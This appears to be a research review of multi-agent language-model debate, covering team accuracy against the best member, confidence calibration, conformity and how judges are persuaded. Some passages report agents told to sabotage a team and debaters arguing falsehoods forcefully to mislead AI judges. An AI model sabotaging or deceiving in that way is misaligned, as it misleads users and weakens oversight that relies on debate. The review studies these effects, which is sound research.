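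Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and the error is the total distance between its ranking and the US Coast Guard's. The researchers gave one agent the experts' reasoning about every item. They then compared that agent working alone with a team that did not know who the expert was and a team that did.

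This design divides the team's shortfall into two parts. Any improvement when the team is told who the expert is shows how much it had lost by failing to identify the expert. Any remaining gap between the informed team and the expert alone shows how much it lost by failing to use what the expert knows. On Lost at Sea, naming the expert helped only modestly, and informed teams still did much worse than the expert alone, even with prompts tuned to encourage the other agents to defer.

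By contrast, human teams in the studies that Pappu and colleagues cite reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. The language-model teams for these tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small models from 2024, so the contrast may not hold for newer models.

A further set of tests used five question-and-answer benchmarks and models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Here the researchers measured the shortfall as a share of the best member's score:

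(best member − team) / best member.

The teams fell short of their best member's score by 6.3% to 41.1% of that score. For example, a team that scored 75% when its best member scored 80% would have a shortfall of 6.25%. The researchers tested 100 problems from each benchmark. When they named an expert, they told the team which model had the most expertise on that problem, but not that its answer was right.

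The shortfall may come partly from compromise. In the conversations, agents often looked for a position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more tended to perform worse, and larger teams compromised more. On a ranking task, compromise hurts because averaging a good ranking with three poor ones produces a ranking worse than the good one. Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged this way, so compromise may not explain all the benchmark losses.

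The link between compromise and poor results is also only a correlation. Hard problems could cause both, by producing more disagreement and more errors. Seeking agreement had a benefit too, since teams lost little accuracy when one member was told to sabotage them. An agent that gives every member's view some weight will underuse an expert but limit the damage a saboteur can do.

Shortfall from the best member is a demanding standard, and it doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. In the earlier example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, an immediate vote has a shortfall of 12% even without debate. Telling the team which member is the expert makes the standard fairer, because the team then knows whom to follow.

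### The case for mixing models

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) recommend mixed groups. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, they argue that debate often fails to beat simple single-model methods, but that mixing different models improves debate. Laddha and colleagues cite the same paper to support their finding that debate lowers accuracy.

Both conclusions can be true, because a mixed debate can improve on same-model debate without beating the best member. In the GPT, Llama and Mistral results, three GPTs scored 94.4% on GSM8K after debate and three Llamas scored 84.2%. The weighted average of those scores for a team of one GPT and two Llamas is 87.6%, but the team scored 92.8%. Mixed teams beat their weighted average in 18 of 21 cases. A mixed team beat a debate between copies of its strongest model only once, by 0.2 points.

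Mixing models is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which one is best for a task. Its value also depends on how close the models are in ability. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 did better together than either did alone, but ChatGPT did worse when paired with the much weaker LLaMA. Similarly, under the voting formula, adding two weaker models to a strong one can improve the verdict only if the weaker models are accurate enough.

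Weaker models may also be more useful as sources of ideas than as voters. Wynn and colleagues discuss Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 method in which a final model combines other models' responses into one answer. Its developers found that models wrote better responses after seeing other models' outputs, even lower-quality ones. With this method, a weak response can add a useful detail without counting as a vote for its conclusion.

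A fair test would also give the strong model as much computation as the group. In the experiments with GPT, Llama and Mistral, a three-agent debate takes at least nine model calls, three for the initial answers and three for each round of revision. Three GPT copies that voted without debating used three calls and scored 75.6% on CommonsenseQA, 81.4% on MMLU and 94.0% on GSM8K. After debate, two GPTs and a Llama scored 74.0%, 81.0% and 94.6% on the same benchmarks, so using at least three times as many calls brought no clear benefit.

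Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with a single agent that had ten times the usual output limit and instructions to check its work. Their debates used ten copies of one model, so the comparison tests the effect of discussion, not the effect of adding a weaker model.

| Test and model | Single agent with longer limit | Tokens per problem | Ten-agent debate | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
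| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 619 | 60.7% | 17,401 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 1,536 | 62.0% | 28,631 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 1,408 | 45.0% | 18,723 |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 630 | 58.8% | 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 18.7% | 1,543 | 20.7% | 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% | 1,109 | 39.3% | 17,809 |

The single agent did better in four of the six comparisons while using a small fraction of the tokens, because it stopped long before reaching its limit. Debate's only large lead was with Qwen on GSM-Hard, where it won by more than 15 points, but self-correction without peers did even better. The equivalent test for a mixed team would give all of the team's tokens to its best member, for repeated attempts or longer checking, and compare that model's verdicts with the team's on the same questions.

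## Is the more confident model more often right?

When two debaters disagree, a simple rule is to follow the one that reports higher confidence. The rule works only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is a different property, and a model can have either one without the other.

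| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model can be badly overconfident and still be more confident when it is right. If two copies of such a model disagree, and one reports 95% confidence and the other 85%, the copy reporting 95% is right. Another model can be perfectly calibrated on average without its confidence being any help in choosing between two copies.

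Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 1, and Model B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Confidence before any exchange

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. They also recorded what they call implicit confidence, the probability the model assigned to the letter of its final answer. Standard deviations are in brackets.

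| | 18,406 right answers | 6,094 wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99.45 (2.16) | 97.20 (6.58) | 2.25 |
| Implicit confidence | 91.69 (15.94) | 87.14 (19.93) | 4.55 |

The copies were right 75% of the time but stated an average confidence of almost 99, so they were heavily overconfident. Their right answers had higher confidence on average, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that the difference is of little use for settling a single dispute.

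The gap in implicit confidence is twice as wide, but those scores also vary far more. Divided by the typical standard deviation, the gap is about 0.46 for stated confidence and 0.25 for implicit confidence. If the scores followed normal distributions, the AUROC would be about 0.63 for stated confidence and 0.57 for implicit confidence. Scores that pile up near 100 can't be normally distributed, so these AUROC values are rough.

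The averages also mix easy questions with hard ones, while a tie-breaker is needed only when the copies disagree. Hao and colleagues report stated confidence for 4,570 of the 5,200 answers to such questions, in three groups with averages between 96.4 and 97.4. Only 37% of the 5,200 answers were right. On the other questions, nearly all of them unanimous, the published figures imply an average confidence of about 99.5 and an accuracy of about 85%. This difference alone would produce about half of the 2.25-point gap, even if confidence were no higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. The gap that could help settle a dispute is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

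Bertalanič and Fortuna found similarly small gaps in their teams of ten copies before any exchange.

| Model | Stated confidence when right | Stated confidence when wrong | Share of scores at exactly 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 97.6 | 81.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.6 | 95.0 | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 78.5% |

The gap for Qwen is 1.6 points before rounding. For Llama, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.024, which could easily be due to chance. Ministral had the widest gap, but it gave almost everything the maximum score of 100. If two Ministral copies chose their scores independently, both would choose 100 about 91% of the time, leaving no more confident copy to follow.

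Real teams are even more uniform. In more than half of the Qwen teams and more than half of the Ministral teams, all ten copies stated the same confidence. The researchers' procedure lists peers from most to least confident and breaks tied votes by adding up confidence, so in these teams the order of the list is arbitrary and tied votes stay tied.

### Token probabilities

A model's internal probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than this in some settings. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 3 12B when it chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model's confidence came from the logits, or scores, it assigned to the options "a" and "b".

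To calibrate the model, they divided its logits by 3.3, which they chose by comparing confidence with accuracy on 40,000 questions. This makes the probabilities less extreme, so 99% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 66%. With two options, the division improves calibration but doesn't change discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order from least to most confident.

The contrast with GPT-4o may come from when the researchers measured confidence. Gemma answered at once, while GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first. After a paragraph arguing for option C, the letter C is easy to predict even if the argument is wrong. Hao and colleagues therefore warn against treating their measure as the model's uncertainty before it reasoned. The models and tasks also differ, so timing may not explain the whole contrast. But debaters usually reason before they answer, so the GPT-4o result is the better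 guide to debate.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examines the probabilities of all the tokens in an argument, using debates about how to score student essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores, and another criticised its case. GPT-5-mini graded each response on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence, and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence.

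| | Proposer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between token confidence and grades | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for detecting serious failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

Token confidence therefore carried some information about the quality of an argument, and about twice as much for the proposer as for the critic. These figures are probably optimistic, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities, such as averages, spreads and trends over different parts of a response, and reported the strongest result for each measure.

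An argument can also get a good grade for reasoning and still reach a wrong conclusion. The researchers proposed comparing token probabilities and grades with accuracy on essays, mathematics and factual questions, but their published results cover only essays and don't compare either measure with accuracy. The study therefore can't show whether the more confident debater is more often right.

Token probabilities are hard to compare between debaters in different roles. Through the middle of the responses, the proposer's average token probability was about 0.05 higher than the critic's, although both were copies of the same model. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supporting argument is more predictable, while a critic has more possible objections to choose from. A rule that picked the debater with the higher average would tend to favour the proposer, whichever side was right.

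### How confidence changes during debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured confidence after two rounds of revision. In the table below, the gap is the average confidence of agents with right answers minus that of agents with wrong answers. Accuracy is the share of individual agents that were right, not the accuracy of the team's vote.

| Test and model | Confidence after debate | Accuracy after debate | Gap after debate | Gap after self-correction | Gap after unrelated reasoning |
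|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 97.9 | 56.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 98.1 | 14.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 89.3 | 36.9% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 95.1 | 59.9% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 98.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 84.7 | 43.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

On GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents stated almost the same confidence after debate as after self-correction without peers, though they were right less than half as often after debate. Their average confidence was 98.1 after debate, with 14.4% accuracy, and 97.9 after self-correction, with 37.3% accuracy.

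The confidence gap between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six cases. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, which they say raises confidence whether or not an answer is correct. Their control weakens that explanation, because reading reasoning about unrelated problems narrowed the gap at least as much as debate in four of the six cases, even though agents saw no peer answer to conform to. Average confidence also differed by less than two points between debate and self-correction. Much of the narrowing may come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever that text contains.

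*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tracked confidence in a more adversarial setting. The study ran 60 debates on six policy motions, each time pairing two different models from a pool of ten and assigning each a side. Each model wrote an opening speech before seeing the other side's case, then gave a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

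Only one side can win, so the two bets in a debate should add up to about 100. The average bet should therefore be 50, even if one model is much stronger or one side of the motion is easier to defend. The actual averages were much higher.

| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
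| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets above 75. A debater facing a different model might have had reason to think it was stronger. That reason doesn't apply in the same-model debates, where the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. Even copies that were given the exact odds and opened with a bet of 50 raised their bets as the debate went on.

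These results show that the models were overconfident, but not whether the more confident side is right. Policy motions have no correct answer, and the AI judges were too inconsistent to pick winners reliably, sometimes disagreeing with one another and giving different verdicts on the same debate. The task also differs from peer debate because the models had to defend an assigned side and could not change their answer.

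Kumaran and colleagues found that opposition can instead make models lose too much confidence. After Gemma made its first choice, the researchers showed it advice that they had invented and attributed to another model. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its first choice.

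Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

If the same adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%. A larger drop than rise is therefore correct in this case, and isn't by itself a sign of bias. Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' changes in confidence with this standard and concluded that the models gave opposing advice far too much weight relative to supporting advice.

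They also found a bias in the other direction, toward keeping an answer that the prompt displayed. Gemma changed its choice 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it. It never changed its choice when the answer was displayed and the advice was blank or agreed with it. Displaying the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, although the display contained no new evidence about the city.

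Differences between the tasks help explain why the two studies' results differ. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had to keep defending the same side, and they placed each bet right after a speech in its favour. Gemma was free to switch, had written no argument, and was shown an explicit estimate of the other model's accuracy. In both studies, confidence changed for reasons other than the evidence. Confidence scores taken after an exchange are hard to interpret because they depend partly on what the prompt shows and on the model's assigned role. Initial scores avoid these effects, but in the tests of GPT-4o, Qwen, Ministral and Llama they did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

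### Comparing models of different sizes

Choosing between two different models by their stated confidence also requires that a given number mean about the same thing from both. This condition can fail badly even for models of similar size. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's initial scores, Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 97.6 when it was wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B stated 90.5 when it was right. Following the higher number would therefore tend to favour Qwen even when Llama had the correct answer.

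Prasad and Nguyen's debaters also differed in how high they bet. Against other models, average opening bets ranged from 65.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.1 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers found no correlation between overconfidence and model scale or benchmark performance. But they tested only ten models, from several families and some of undisclosed size, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which larger models were more overconfident on difficult tasks, while smaller ones were overconfident on all kinds of tasks. If that pattern holds, any correction for model size would also have to account for the difficulty of the question.

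Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus on the same questions. They standardised the confidence scores within each model and warned that the results don't justify comparing confidence across the two.

Ignoring differences in scale can do a lot of harm. Suppose the large and small models from the earlier two-option example, which are 80% and 60% accurate and make independent errors, each have either high or low confidence.

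| | Share of answers | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, high | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Large model, low | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Small model, high | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| Small model, low | 50% | 95% | 40% |

Each model is right more often when its stated confidence is higher. But the small model's stated confidence is always higher than the large model's, so following the more confident model means always following the small one, which gives 60% accuracy. Replacing each stated confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that level, and then following the higher number, means following the small model only when its confidence is high and the large model's is low. This gives 83.75% accuracy, almost four points better than the large model alone.

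This correction requires questions with known answers that resemble the ones in the debate. Kumaran and colleagues' value of 3.3, for instance, came from one model answering one kind of question. Rescaling also can't separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones if the original scores don't. If both models in the example gave 100% confidence for every answer, the correction would turn those scores into 80% and 60%, and the rule would always choose the large model's answer, for an accuracy of 80%. To do better, a model has to give different scores to its right and wrong answers, which training might achieve.

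## Does the more confident side persuade peers and judges?

Stated confidence is a poor guide to which debater is right, but it could still affect which one wins. A debater might give way because its opponent states a higher confidence score or writes in an assertive tone. A model that is certain of its own answer might also be harder to persuade, regardless of how confident its opponent appears. Ordinary debates mix these effects, since one response can combine a high score, firm wording and a good argument. To separate them, an experiment has to vary one and hold the rest fixed.

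### Two reasoning models debate cause and effect

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had Qwen3-32B debate a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A randomly chosen model answered first and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The second model read that response and either agreed, which ended the debate, or criticised it. The first model could then defend its answer or change it. If it defended its answer, the second model had the last word. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1, apparently measured on the questions each model answered first.

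Both models changed their answers more often when the opponent stated higher confidence. Vamosi and Forkert leave open whether the models responded to the score or whether confident critiques were better. In one of their transcripts, the models debated whether to study the effect of supply on price by looking at the overall correlation, or case by case according to demand, which nobody had observed. Qwen3 chose the case-by-case method with a confidence of 1.0. DeepSeek-R1 objected, with 0.9, that nobody can adjust for something unobserved. Qwen3 replied, again with 1.0, that the question was about the correct method in principle. DeepSeek-R1 conceded and repeated this argument, so it may have been persuaded by the argument rather than by Qwen3's higher score.

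Question difficulty could also produce the pattern. Both models gave lower confidence scores on harder questions. On an easy question, an opponent is more likely to be both confident and right, and the correction may be easier for a mistaken model to follow. Confident opponents would then win more often even if the scores had no effect on either model.

The scores also covered a narrow range. Vamosi and Forkert had told both models to be confident, and no score was below 60%. A run without scores would have helped to isolate the effect of the scores, but they did not attempt one. The main experiment had already taken 380 hours.

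Even when the first speaker was wrong with a stated confidence above 90%, debate corrected the answer in 577 cases. If each model opened half of the debates, first speakers were wrong about 1,900 times, so these cases make up roughly 30% of their errors. Vamosi and Forkert don't report how many confident errors went uncorrected, so it's unclear whether debate corrected confident errors less often than hesitant ones. They estimate that trusting the first speaker's confidence, without consulting the second model, would have lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. That figure equals 577 divided by 10,112, so it seems to leave out any cases where the second model talked the first out of a confident right answer.

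### The displayed number by itself

A clean test would change only the stated confidence, say from 60% to 95%, while giving the listener the same opposing answer and argument. No such experiment on peer debate seems to have been published, though some studies come close.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, compared debates with and without confidence scores. The prompt with scores instructs debaters to pay special attention to them as a sign of how reliable each argument is, while the other prompt leaves out every mention of confidence. Any difference in results could therefore come from the instruction or from the scores. The debaters also choose their own scores, so arguments with higher scores differ in content as well as score.

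The adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment had a stated accuracy but gave no argument. A stated accuracy is a sound reason to give advice more weight because it describes a track record, whereas a debater's confidence in its own answer is a sound reason only if the debater is well calibrated. Agents may also ignore confidence cues or react to them inappropriately, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* warns.

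In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) used two copies of one model as a listener and its peer, and changed only how they described the peer. The peer always gave the answer that the listener had ranked second when working alone.

| Description of the peer | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 51% |
| High school diploma | 46% |
| Employer | 54% |
| Employee | 52% |
| Expert in the question's subject | 55% |
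| Expert in another subject | 48% |

A label with no reasoning behind it can sway a listener, but most of the differences between labels were small. The listener changed 46% of its answers even when the peer was labeled as having only a high school diploma. The largest effect was on GPQA, where the listener changed 72% of its answers for an expert in the subject and 46% for an expert in something else, though this result rests on only 198 questions. A displayed confidence score might work in much the same way, but it applies to one answer rather than to the speaker in general, as a degree does.

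### Does certainty protect a listener?

Cho and colleagues also measured how much probability the listener gave to each option before it heard from its peer. The listener changed its answer most often when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. They call the second probability "perceived confidence", but it is the listener's own estimate, and the peer gave no indication of how confident it was.

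Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. If a listener gives its own answer a probability of 0.45 and the peer's 0.40, evidence that favours the peer's answer by 1.2 to 1 makes that answer the more probable one. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the evidence must favour the peer's answer by more than 18 to 1. On average, listeners changed 48% of their answers when the peer gave the option they ranked second and 29% when it gave the option they considered least likely. Switching to the second choice lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

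This is compatible with the finding by Laustsen and colleagues that models with more consistent answers were, if anything, easier to sway. They compared different models, while Cho and colleagues compared different questions. A model can resist more on the questions it is surest about and still give way more than another model that is less sure of everything.

Stated confidence is a weaker predictor of which copies will switch answers. In Hao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, copies that kept their answers had earlier stated an average confidence of 97.4. The average was 96.7 for copies that held firm when they reviewed their own work but switched after seeing only their peers' answers. Scores within each group varied by 5 to 7 points, so a gap of 0.7 is almost no help in predicting which copy will switch. The probability of the answer's letter was only slightly more informative, at 88.6 for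 copies that kept their answers and 85.8 for those that switched.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found a clearer link when models faced several turns of persuasion. Answers that began with lower confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, were more likely to change, and confidence fell turn by turn before the change. Asking for a confidence score also affected how well models held on to their answers, by amounts that varied widely between models. The paper suggests that stating confidence brings out doubts that would otherwise stay hidden. If so, asking a listener how sure it is may change the resistance researchers are trying to measure.

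### Assertive and hesitant wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how tone affects judges, though not peers. In its benchmark, EMBER, a judge model chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. The researchers added phrases of certainty, such as "very confidently", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", without changing what either response claimed. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct response. "Plain" means the response had neither kind of phrase.

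| Judge | Both plain | Correct plain, wrong confident | Correct confident, wrong plain | Correct hesitant, wrong confident | Correct hesitant, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 84.1% | 67.4% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.3% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 93.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
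| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

Assertive phrases made a response less persuasive than plain wording. All five judges were more accurate when a plain correct response faced a confident wrong one than when both were plain. Hesitant phrases reduced persuasiveness even more. When the correct response was hesitant and the wrong one confident, Llama-3-8B did little better than chance. A debater therefore seems to gain from confidence mainly when its opponent expresses doubt.

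The penalty for confident phrases may partly reflect clumsy writing. One confident response reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." People checked the wording for naturalness, but a judge might still penalize a phrase like that for its awkwardness rather than its certainty.

When a hesitant correct response faced a confident wrong one, the smaller Llama judge (8 billion parameters) scored 24.8 points lower and the larger one (70 billion) scored 12.7 points lower. The larger judge also started from a higher score, so it had fewer close decisions to get wrong.

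In another part of the benchmark, hesitant wording made some model judges reject more correct answers to factual questions, even though the judges had reference answers for comparison. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly but only 47.8% when they included phrases of doubt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Human judges were nearly unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hesitant ones, though they rated only 100 items in each condition.

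These judges read short responses without supporting arguments and had no earlier answer of their own. A peer in a debate has its opponent's reasons and its own earlier answer in the prompt, so the effect may be much larger or smaller there.

### A confident falsehood against a neutral truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had two agents debate questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. The other received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. Each made a single statement under the same word limit, from 30 to 300 words. A judge then picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

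The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. The confidence-weighted version counts each decision in proportion to the judge's confidence, *c*:

weighted rate = (sum of *c* over the wrong decisions) / (sum of *c* over all decisions).

Agarwal and Khanna calculate *c* by dividing the judge's rating by 5 and multiplying the result by the probability that the model assigns to its choice when the only options are "Answer A" and "Answer B".

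| Question | Judge's choice | Rating | Probability | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truth | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Truth | 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Falsehood | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The plain override rate is 1/3, or 33%. The weighted rate is 0.90/1.80, or 50%, because the judge was most confident when it was wrong. If its only mistake had been on question 2 instead, the weighted rate would have been 0.30/1.80, or 17%.

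Agarwal and Khanna describe the weighted rate as a measure of how strongly a judge believes its errors, but it only compares a judge's confidence in its errors with its confidence in its other decisions. A judge with a *c* of 0.9 on every question gets the same score as one with a *c* of 0.3 on every question if they make the same number of mistakes.

The study tested five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Even the small ones wrote falsehoods that misled the judge, often with high confidence. The weighted rate at which judges were misled did not fall steadily as judges got larger. Most models were misled least often when statements were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer statements, the rate stayed fairly low for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 but climbed for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Phi-4 also stated fairly high confidence when it was wrong, so being larger did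 not make it more cautious.

The design can't isolate the effect of the judge's size, because the same model plays all three roles, so a larger judge also gets a larger persuader arguing for the falsehood and a larger explainer giving the truth. It can't isolate the effect of tone either, because the confident side is always the false one. A control in which both sides argued neutrally would show how often the judge picks the falsehood anyway, perhaps because it shares the misconception. EMBER's results suggest that confident phrases alone would not have helped the false side against a plainly stated truth, so the false side's success probably came more from its emotional appeal or from the judge's own beliefs.

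### Why debate has sometimes helped judges

Earlier experiments on judged debate were more encouraging. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges reached the truth more often when the debaters were more persuasive. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found settings in which a weak judge could use a debate between stronger models to tell which answer was right. These results are compatible with Agarwal and Khanna's because persuasion can favour either side. Greater persuasiveness helps a judge if it benefits the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent, and Khan and colleagues found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the truth.

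Khan and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite answers and told both to win. Agarwal and Khanna also assigned opposite answers, but told only the debater defending the false one to win. CRAwDAD didn't assign sides, so a model that recognised its mistake could concede.

The evidence available to the judge also differed. Khan and colleagues' debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and they could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. A debater with the right answer can usually find a passage to quote, and a confident tone cannot make up for the lack of one. The judge in Agarwal and Khanna's test had only the two statements and its own knowledge.

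A debater that can reply has a chance to expose a confident bluff. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) offers some evidence from human judges, who rated their confidence before and after hearing from AI systems. The study scored these ratings with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 when two systems debated, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 when a single adviser argued unopposed, which also left judges notably overconfident. Debate added both a second speaker and the chance to reply, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

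Letting debaters reply to each other doesn't guarantee a good result. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested debates between two models over whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. It scored the verdicts with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every error. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.0 over ten runs and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 77.3. When the two debated from assigned sides, the score fell to 62.1 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 71.0 with Llama as judge.

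The debaters made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed", but they also misstated the requirements of the task, so tone alone can't explain the drop. Most of the drop came from errors that the judge missed, which means the debater defending the faulty response won too often.

Chen and colleagues explain the risk with a game theory model called cheap talk, in which messages are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Each debater benefits from winning, whether or not it is right. If the judge expects the messages to be uninformative and ignores them, the debaters have no reason to make them informative. This outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Competition alone therefore can't guarantee that a debate will help. The argument doesn't rule out better outcomes, and Chen and colleagues regard the results of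 Khan and Kenton as examples.

In the theory, an ideal judge would ignore empty talk and so lose nothing by listening to it. The lower scores in the experiment show that real judges give it some weight. The gap of almost nine points between GPT-4o-mini and Llama suggests that the choice of judge mattered a good deal.

### Are larger judges harder to persuade?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied the judge while keeping the advocates the same. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both parties. A judge model then read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided the case.

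Each advocate is assigned a party at random, so it should win about half of its cases if the judge ignores who argues better. Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability by how far the results depart from an even split. If one advocate wins 75% of its cases against another, the judge scores 0.25 for that pair. The table converts the average score over all pairs into the favoured advocate's win rate.

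The next column comes from a separate test in which the judge first decides a case from the facts alone, then gets a fresh prompt that adds an argument for the opposite conclusion. The last column shows the share of decisions that changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties.

| Judge | Favoured advocate's win rate | Changed after a one-sided argument | Changed when the order was swapped |
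|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60.3% | 11% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, more thinking | 67.0% | 44% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 62.2% | 19% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 82% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 69.5% | 93% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 61.8% | 72% | 31.0% |

With two advocates, a judge's size has no consistent effect on how persuadable it is. Claude Sonnet was less persuadable than the smaller Claude Haiku, but the larger Qwen was more persuadable than the smaller one. GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability score of all. This seems to be because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, which would split its verdicts almost evenly between the advocates. It usually gave in to a one-sided argument, and swapping the order of the parties changed more than half of its decisions.

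One-sided arguments swayed the larger commercial models much less than the smaller ones, but Qwen3-32B changed its decision more often than Qwen3-8B. When the prompt also contained the judge's earlier decision, Qwen3-32B changed its decision less often than Qwen3-8B (69% versus 78%).

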